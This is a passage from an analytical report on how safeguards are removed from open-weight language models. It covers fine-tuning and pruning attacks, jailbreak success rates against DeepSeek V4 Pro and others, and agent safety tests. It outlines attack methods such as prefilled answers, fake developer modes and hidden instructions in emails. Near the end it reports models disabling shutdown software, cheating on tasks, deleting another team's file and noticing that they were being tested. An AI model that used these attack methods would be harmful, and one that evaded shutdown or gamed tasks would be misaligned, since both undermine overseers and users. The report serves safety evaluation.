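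The explanation that the attack works through shared safety neurons is also uncertain. In a test on the stand-in model, Gemma 3 1B, the generator succeeded 53.6% of the time after training on known jailbreaks alone, 65.3% with a reward for success added, and 73.2% with the neuron reward as well. Most of the success came from learning to write jailbreaks, and the test doesn't show whether the neuron reward helps on a different model. A generator trained with Gemma also succeeded 43.8% of the time on xAI's Grok-3-beta, which has no known open relative. That result makes the attack look more general but weakens the argument that it works only between closely related models.

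Puzzler did better than the generator on every target without using a stand-in model. The advantage of open weights in this comparison is that an attacker can do most of the work offline, where the provider can't see the failed attempts.

Open weights may matter more for universal prompts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* argued in 2025 that attackers can optimise universal jailbreaks on open models and reuse them, while no black-box method could produce ones that work on large frontier models. The results in *NeuroStrike* neither support nor contradict this, because its generator writes a new prompt for each request.

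### Hosted models in 2026

An attacker doesn't need a prompt to transfer between models when the target is a hosted copy of an open model, such as Llama or Qwen on a commercial service. The attacker can download the same weights, and a prompt that works on them should work on the hosted copy unless the provider's system prompt, template or filters interfere. The evidence shows that prompts prepared on open models sometimes work on closed models, and that this is more likely when the models are similar. It doesn't give a success rate for 2026. *NeuroStrike* targeted Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, which Google has since replaced.

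Provider-side filters add another barrier. A suffix that draws attention away from a harmful request may stop the model from refusing, but the harmful answer must still pass any output filter. Angell and colleagues recommend such external classifiers because providers can update them without retraining the model. Mazeika and colleagues point out that these filters can be evaded, since a jailbroken model can help a user disguise its answer, for instance by encoding it.

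A low success rate on a hosted model doesn't show whether the model or a filter stopped the attack. Suppose that 53% of 2,000 prompts get past the model's own refusals and a filter then blocks 90% of the harmful answers. The measured success rate is about 5%, but roughly 106 prompts still work. Whether the attacker can send all 2,000 depends on how soon the provider notices the failed attempts.

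## Retrained and edited copies

A change to a model's parameters is permanent, whereas a provider can block a jailbreak prompt once someone notices it, and an intervention on activations lasts only while the attacker's code is running. The person who makes the change can save the result as an ordinary model file and upload it, and anyone who downloads it has a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak prompt. Only the first person needs any expertise, and nobody can recall the copies. Lasting changes therefore matter more for misuse than run-time experiments do, although researchers learn most about how refusal works from those experiments.

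People make such copies by training the model further or by editing its parameters directly, for example to remove the refusal direction.

### Retraining on ten examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They did the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Developers use the same kind of training to teach refusals, but with answers that refuse. The researchers then gave the models 330 other requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that got a 5.

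| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |

Ten examples can hardly cover eleven categories, so the models must have learned from a few harmful answers to comply with harmful requests in general. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training makes relatively superficial changes to a model.

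They also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful and trained the models only to put obedience first. These raised the rate from 0% to as much as 72.1% for Llama and 87.3% for GPT-3.5. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples. A provider that screens training data for harmful content could therefore miss this attack, and anyone who fine-tunes downloaded weights faces no such screening.

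### Weakening refusal by accident

Retraining can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, the share of answers with the top harm rating was about 5% for GPT-3.5 and under 1% for Llama. It rose to 31.8% and 16.1% after training on one collection, and to 23.9% and 12.1% after training on another. After training on a third, made of questions about images, Llama's share rose from 0% to 18.8%.

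The researchers suggest that a model may lose some of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its tendency to refuse. Mixing refusals into the training data helped somewhat. In the first GPT-3.5 test, it lowered the rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the model's starting rate. A company that adapts a Llama model for customer service could therefore unknowingly publish a less safe copy unless it repeats the safety tests after training.

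### A distilled DeepSeek model beside three closed ones

In February 2025, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI repeated this kind of test on newer models in *Illusory Safety*. They fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and three closed models that their providers let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They trained each model on 3,000 to 5,000 examples, some or all of them harmful. The training also taught the models to respond to a particular jailbreak phrase, so the attack combined retraining with a prompt.

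Before the training, the models refused almost everything in the StrongREJECT set, and Gemini had the highest average harmfulness score, at 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. No topic seemed to have special protection. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, models answered even the most-refused request seven times.

Murphy and colleagues found one version that scored even better, giving the DeepSeek model a harmfulness score of over 93% and a refusal rate of 1.7%. But when they read the answers, they saw that the model had stopped reasoning and the quality had dropped badly. They therefore reported a different version, whose answers they had checked by hand and found were usually detailed.

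The test can't be used to rank the four models, because the amount and mixture of training data differed. It also provides little evidence about R1 itself, which the researchers tested only with jailbreak prompts. The comparison does show that keeping the weights secret gave no protection here, since the providers offered fine-tuning. But Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the closed models' answers would have stopped the attacks they used, and a provider can add one at any time.

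### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked how much of a model someone would have to remove to end its refusals. They studied Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat and gave every single weight a score:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a given answer, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight $W_{ij}$ became zero. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.06, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.005, so a large weight can matter less than a small one.

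The researchers computed the scores once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary helpful answers. They then looked for weights that ranked high for refusals but not for helpfulness. Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, raised attack success on 100 AdvBench requests to nearly 100%. When they instead removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, without sparing those that also mattered for helpfulness, the 7B model's average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

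That drop is larger than it looks. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the other three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. The model had lost all the ability those tests measure. The guessing baseline also makes the main result less impressive, because Wei and colleagues count a model as still useful if its accuracy stays above 0.5. A model at that threshold has lost about 40% of its lead over guessing.

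Their second method did less damage. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, called ranks, and the researchers removed patterns that mattered for refusals but not for other answers. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%) was enough. In one example, accuracy stayed at 0.58, while attack success reached 71% with the standard system prompt and over 90% in two tests without it.

These percentages show that removing a small part of Llama 2 is enough to end most refusals. Refusal may also be stored elsewhere, since the search may have found only one of many sets whose removal would have this effect, as with attention heads. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained no refusal keywords, so some of the successes may be garbled answers.

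Their last experiment is the most informative about retraining. If refusal depended only on the weights they had identified, freezing those weights during fine-tuning should preserve it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless instructions while freezing different shares of the weights, starting with those most important for safety.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
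|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Retraining on 100 examples still produced an attack success rate of 89% when two thirds of the model was frozen. Retraining probably creates new routes around the old mechanism. The small share of critical weights therefore explains why a direct edit can be so small, but not why retraining works.

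The top row also seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, who found a harm rate of only 16.1% after training the same Llama on a full dataset of harmless instructions. Grading probably explains much of the gap, since they counted only answers with the highest harm rating, while Wei and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase. Training settings may also matter, because Qi and colleagues followed Meta's recommendations for their main result and found that more aggressive settings generally weakened safety further.

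### Counting the copies

Most people who share such copies use Hugging Face, the main public site for open models. Four counts from 2025 and 2026 give different totals for these copies, largely because they measure different things.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the links between models and their training data to find models without safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched model names and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs also began with a word search, then used GPT-5 to sort the results into originals, repackaged copies and false hits. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a figure for copies made by one method, removing the refusal direction.

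| Count | Period | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To early 2025 | 11,598 | Any model without safeguards, even if it never had any |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that match the search words |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Models whose safety training someone has deliberately removed |
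| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Copies with the refusal direction edited out |

The first number is the least useful for this purpose. The most downloaded model included in it, with about 20 million downloads, is a pretrained Mistral 7B that never had any safety training to remove. The word search relies on labels, so it misses altered copies whose names don't hint at the change. Its terms also include "roleplay", which doesn't always mean that someone has tampered with refusals. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgments, so the sorting's error rate is unknown.

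All the counts are small compared with the total number of models on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories there at the end of February 2026. The models that 10a Labs identified would be about half a percent of them.

The number is growing quickly, though. NPR's figure of 6,000 is up from about 600 in 2024. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that makes the edit with a single command came into use. The average then rose to about 338 a month, and the tool produced more than half of the new originals in early 2026.

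Other people then compress the originals so that they run on ordinary computers. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, and three accounts made 52% of all these copies. The copies remain available after an original is deleted, and some are on other sites. 10a Labs argues that acting against the few large redistributors would affect availability more than acting against the thousand or so people who make originals.

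Most of the copies are based on Llama or Qwen, each with roughly 30% of the total, calculated from shares given by 10a Labs. Models of Chinese origin made up 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed between 43% and 51% since. Qwen accounts for four fifths of them, which leaves DeepSeek with at most about 8% of the total, although some copies of its distilled models may be counted under Llama or Qwen. These shares don't show which family's refusals are easiest to remove. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used, and 41% of all entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits home computers.

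### How much refusal and ability remain

A label such as "uncensored" is only the uploader's description. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 original ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the originals. One original, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B, complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300, its judgment of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of cases.

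Larger modified models did not comply more often than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap between models with and without safeguards, 69% against 23%, but they measured it using refusal keywords. A substantial share of requests still failed in both studies, so it is an exaggeration to say that the typical copy "will never say no".

There is less evidence about how modification affects a model's ability. Sokhansanj concludes that modified models keep their performance on harmless tasks, but the evaluation measured only responses to unsafe requests. About 3% of those responses were errors or nonsense, which rules out widespread breakdown but not a moderate loss of skill. Controlled experiments provide better evidence. Arditi and colleagues found only small changes on standard tests after removing the refusal direction. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues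 (2025) compared that edit with fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and found that the edit better preserved the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions. A careful edit therefore reduces ability only slightly, but nobody has measured how many of the thousands of public copies were made with careful edits.

### What downloads can reveal

The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million recorded downloads. One ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. Using modified copies is therefore more than a tiny hobby, but it is a small part of open-model use.

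The download total counts file transfers, and Hugging Face does not publish how many people made them. Someone who starts a new rented machine every day may download the same model each time, while a developer may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people through an application. The total excludes copies on other sites, and figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories.

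The models run on private computers, where neither their developers nor Hugging Face can see the conversations, so even a perfect count of users wouldn't show what they ask. 10a Labs came somewhat closer to measuring actual use by searching the code-sharing site GitHub, where it found 1,643 applications that use or recommend modified models. GPT-5 classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, for instance because the applications' developers present them as tools for fraud or hacking, and the rest as ambiguous. This is evidence of what some of these developers intend, but it doesn't show whether the applications work or have harmed anyone.

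Beyond that, the evidence of misuse is anecdotal. NPR reports, for example, that a member of an extremist chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. People also have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. Security researchers need to analyse malicious code, and police may want to simulate an attack. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model while investigating a break-in, because commercial American models refused to examine some of the code.

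### What the base model can do

Removing refusals does not teach a model anything. A copy that will answer every question about pathogens is dangerous only if its answers are correct and add something to what a person could find elsewhere. Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure the two parts together:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

Accuracy comes from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark on hazardous subjects, and the compliance rate comes from open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The "safety gap" is how much the product of the two changes when someone removes the safeguards. For example, if a model answers 60% of the WMDP questions correctly and its compliance rate rises from 5% to 95%, the product rises from 0.03 to 0.57, a gap of 0.54.

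The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, and the gap grew with size. This supports the argument that the danger of a copy depends on its base model. The absolute values are less meaningful, because a model that guessed on every four-choice question would get a quarter of them right and, with the same change in compliance, show a gap of 0.225. Knowing the right option is also easier than giving instructions that work.

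OpenAI ran a more demanding test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

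Retraining cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without lowering the model's score on a general science benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues could not jailbreak the same model by steering its activations, so a model that resists steering can evidently still be retrained to comply.

The released version's refusals also hid abilities that a developer testing only that version would have missed. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the approximate human expert baseline of 20%.

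The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and lost on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek R1 model with web access.

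Retraining for hacking achieved little. The original model had not refused those tasks, so it had no ability hidden behind refusals. Any gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error. Every model tested failed completely in simulated networks unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

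OpenAI was testing its own product, but it used some of its best training methods and published enough detail to make the result informative. Wallace and colleagues admit that better data or tools could have drawn out more ability. They did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison may overstate how advanced gpt-oss was relative to them. They also saw little benefit from cutting some biology data roughly in half before training, since gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model without that cut.

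The result is evidence about one model from August 2025. By the spring of 2026, open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to NPR's summary of the *International AI Safety Report*. Hall also cites Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who says that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can let it run code or act by itself. A test of the model alone may miss what a copy can do inside such a system.

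*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case retraining as a necessary test before any open release of a frontier model. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the concern. Skill matters less, however, when users can download copies with the safeguards already removed.

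Wallace and colleagues point out a risk in comparing each release only with the open models already available. If every new model adds 3 points to the best existing score on a dangerous task, each developer can truthfully call the added risk small, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points.

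## Safety tests of the released model families

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly report on their models as released, and outside testers mostly attack those models with prompts. These tests cover much larger and newer models than the laboratory studies, but their results depend heavily on whether the tester ran the bare weights or used a provider's service.

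### What the developers report

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained and tested the Llama 3 and 3.1 models for safety. The training used adversarial requests, which the models should refuse, and borderline requests, which sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Meta then measured how often the models answered adversarial requests and how often they refused borderline ones, because training that reduces one error tends to increase the other. The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety examples than the 70B model to reach similar results. Most laboratory studies of Llama use the 8B model, so the refusals they examine come from a different mixture of training data than those of the larger models.

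Meta also had specialists attack the models over several turns, for example with invented scenarios or requests that gradually became more harmful. In a separate study, 62 internal volunteers attempted hacking exercises with and without the model's help, and the model gave them no significant advantage over an internet search.

Llama Guard 3, the filter that Meta released with Llama 3.1, is a fine-tuned 8B Llama model that sorts prompts and answers into hazard categories. In Meta's tests it cut harmful answers by 65% on average, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests. Meta also ran a comparison with other companies' models, which outsiders can't repeat because Meta kept its test requests private and did not name the competitors.

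Alibaba has put more of its published safety work into filters. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers reasoning, coding, knowledge and languages at length but gives no jailbreak results. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One version classifies a complete prompt or answer, while another checks an answer token by token as the model writes it, so a service can stop a harmful answer partway through. Both use a middle label, "controversial", for content that only some policies would allow. The Qwen team also used the guard to provide rewards for training a safer copy of Qwen3 4B, which put the improvement in the model's weights rather than in a separate filter.

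DeepSeek's report on V3, from December 2024, is almost entirely about architecture, training and capability. The first R1 paper, a month later, mentions a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. A fuller version, published in *Nature* in September 2025, adds that DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The *Nature* version rates R1's own safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much better when DeepSeek's "risk control system" is added. It also acknowledges that jailbreaks work on R1 and that fine-tuning could remove its protections.

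A developer's choice of tests also affects how capable its model appears. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own selection, which included tests that no developer could have trained on, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On one private programming test it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI published no refusal results in that evaluation, but the capability gap affects how dangerous V4 Pro's answers to harmful requests might be.

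### What a test through a hosted service measures

When a model is tested through a hosted service, a low attack success rate may be due to the model or to the provider's filter. A high rate is better evidence about the weights, because if 98% of attack prompts succeed, the model itself must have complied with at least 98% of them, unless the service adds something that makes it more compliant.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without extra guardrails, to separate the model's own protection from what the guardrails add. The testers used an interface that did not let them see inside the model. DeepSeek paid for the test at a fee agreed in advance and had no say in the design or the findings.

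Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety score by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its robustness against attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. One range can't simply be subtracted from the other, because the largest loss and the largest gain may belong to different risks. But the guardrails clearly supplied a large part of the protection, and the download doesn't include them. The model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails, but with them it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test.

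Other testers run open models without added protections and closed models with all their usual ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a safety index for which testers run open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, and reach closed models through the developers' own services. CAISI did the same in July when it tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and compared it with DeepSeek V4 and other models.

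| Tester | How it ran open-weight models | How it ran closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | Its own servers, no added filters | Hosted, with the public version's filters |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Locally, no safety classifiers | The developer's own service |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro through an interface, with and without guardrails | GPT-5.6 Sol as a comparison |

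The arrangement in the first two rows is suitable for measuring what a malicious user could get from each model today, but it is a poor way to compare safety training. If a closed model refuses more often, the difference could come entirely from its filters, and without them the model might do no better than DeepSeek.

### R1, V3.1 and the older Llama and Qwen models

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025), covered R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. With a common jailbreak, the updated R1, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

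This doesn't contradict DeepSeek's own description of R1 as moderately safe, because that description rests on a comparison with GPT-4o. In January 2025 the network company Cisco ran an automated jailbreak on 50 HarmBench requests. *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* reports that the jailbreak succeeded on all 50 requests with R1, 96% with Llama 3.1 405B and 86% with GPT-4o. A model can therefore be as safe as GPT-4o and still fail against most determined attempts. The 405B Llama model is also fifty times the size of the one used in most laboratory studies, and its size evidently did not make it resistant.

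Cisco later compared eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek V3.1. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 26% of the time on the most resistant model, a small Gemma 3, and 93% of the time on the weakest, Mistral Large 2. For both the Llama and the Qwen, the success rate was about 70 points higher than with a single message. Most of the request sets in the laboratory literature use single messages, so a low rate on one of them may say little about a patient attacker. (Meta had already used conversations of several turns in its own attacks on Llama 3.1.)

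### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The clearest result on a recent DeepSeek model comes from FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), which tested V4 Pro in May through DeepSeek's official interface. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The service blocked every direct request, but each of three attacks had a success rate of 98% to 100% in every domain.

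| Attack | What the attacker controls | Time needed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that poses as a developer's test mode | The user's prompt | 15 minutes | 100% |
| A claim to special authority | The prompt and the system message | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| A permissive opening written into the answer | The prompt, the system message and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

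The easiest attack on DeepSeek V4 Pro was also the most effective. Struppek and colleagues used, unchanged, a jailbreak that someone had written for an earlier model, DeepSeek V3.2, and shared on social media. If DeepSeek updated its safety training between the two versions, the update did not cover this public jailbreak. DeepSeek could still block the text on its own service, but not in copies of V4 Pro that people have already downloaded.

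The tests went through DeepSeek's official service, so the results include the effect of whatever filters it was running in May. Almost all the attacks succeeded, so the filters stopped very few of them and the model itself must have complied almost every time. The perfect score on direct requests is harder to interpret, because a filter could have blocked some of those requests before the model could refuse.

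The write-up doesn't give the number of requests or name the grader. The rates would fit 250 requests in five groups of 50, where a single failure gives 98% in one group and 99.6% overall, but this is only a guess. If it is right, the 95% interval around the 100% result starts at about 98.5%, so sampling error hardly matters, though grader error could matter more. Struppek and colleagues report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, which addresses the common objection that jailbreaks make answers useless.

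They describe the attacks as suitable for people with little skill. That is true of the first, which only has to be copied. The times for the other two are estimates from professional testers, and a beginner might need much longer to find wording that works.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, has the same weakness as V4 Pro. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

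Closed models also vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58 to develop, and jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. All three attacks on V4 Pro would count as universal by this definition, and one was free. Keeping weights secret therefore allows a provider to add strong safeguards, but the results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a provider may not do so.

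The FAR.AI result applies to the V4 Pro of May 2026. According to Concordia AI, the August version was substantially safer than the April one, although jailbreaks still greatly reduced its safety scores. Neither test covers DeepSeek's newest open model, V4.1-Flash.

### The mid-2026 and December comparisons

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, under the same conditions. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model, and reported the most effective one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the jailbreak, and appeared more robust than the other Chinese open models in the test, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than they did, though many more than the American models.

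With 30 requests, a single answer changes a rate by 3.3 percentage points, so only large differences between models mean much. The best jailbreak also tended to make GLM-5.2's cyber answers less detailed, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks that prevent a refusal can also make the answer worse.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. These tasks were worded without a stated malicious purpose, as a security researcher would word them. A test made only of openly malicious requests would have missed this. CAISI stresses that all its figures are a lower limit on misuse, because it attacked the models only with prompts and never changed the weights to remove refusals.

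The Artificial Analysis index combines five evaluations, four of them public. The company developed the fifth, which tests whether models still refuse when users try common adversarial techniques. A model that refused everything would do well on harmful requests, so the index also includes harmless requests on the same subjects, and gives more weight to refusals when combining the two results. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns, and left out subjects such as bias and political preference, where people disagree about the right answer. A high score therefore applies to the cases that are easiest to judge, and doesn't show how a model handles the ambiguous security work that GLM-5.2 never refused.

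The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in the same week, measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Its chemical and biological tests cover 54 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra provided such help in 1.4% of chemical and 2.9% of biological attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon did so in 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking individual items.

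These rates are far below FAR.AI's 98% to 100%, but the two organisations measure different things. Gray Swan reports the share of all individual attempts that succeed, while FAR.AI reports how often a jailbreak works once someone has found a good one. Repeated attempts narrow the gap. If each of 50 attempts had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once about half the time. Attempts on the same request are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower.

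### Tests of how agents behave

Several widely reported results on these models come from tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out longer tasks. These tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. In some, the danger comes from a third party, and in others from how the model completes the task.

CAISI's hijacking tests belong to the first group. An agent works through a user's email, calendar or documents, and one of these contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The user has asked for nothing harmful, so training a model to refuse users' harmful requests doesn't necessarily help. In September 2025, agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American models. In its July 2026 test, CAISI took 31 public hijacking attacks and used a separate set of examples to pick the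 best one for each situation. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. A system that kept devising new attacks for each model had more success, though it needed more attempts on GLM-5.2 than on the other open models.

Shutdown tests need no attacker, and the result mentioned earlier, 40% without guardrails and 12% with them, came from Concordia AI's test of V4 Pro. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports similar work by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that received no money or special access from DeepSeek. In October, Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of V4.1-Flash through the public interface. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

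The 39% and 40% figures are close only by coincidence, since the two groups tested different models in different scenarios, and Fangcun ran its tests through a hosted service. The drop from 39% to 2% is more informative because it suggests that the model usually obeys a clear instruction and that the problem arises when its instructions leave the matter open. In another task, however, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

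Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this especially often in its shutdown tests. It also saw some tendency to look up answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or may treat the danger as unreal and behave worse, so the percentages are a weak guide to what deployed agents do.

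Gray Swan measures cheating, where an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports as its main finding that open models fared worst on the tracker. However, a closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had one of the worst results on cheating, which it did in 62.8% of runs.

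A cheating rate is not a substitute for an attack success rate. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still delete a colleague's files, and another could do careful, honest work for anyone, including a criminal. The white-box studies of refusal are relevant to whether a model will help with harmful requests, but they reveal little about whether it will do harm on its own during a task.

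### DeepSeek's release policy

On December 3, 2026, a week after Concordia AI's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Hosting and release need separate approvals, so DeepSeek may judge a model safe to host but not to release.

For each area of risk, testers assess what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available on a given channel reduce the risk enough (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, *Beijing News*). If DeepSeek plans to release the weights, it must repeat the tests with its hosted service's filters switched off. DeepSeek has less control over what happens to a model after releasing the weights (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

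For each area, DeepSeek also places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models available only through hosted services. ChinaTechNews describes these two reference points, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* gives the conditions for each tier.

| Tier | Capability in the area | Condition for releasing the weights |
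|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the closed frontier | Further analysis and safeguards, then committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin, then committee approval |

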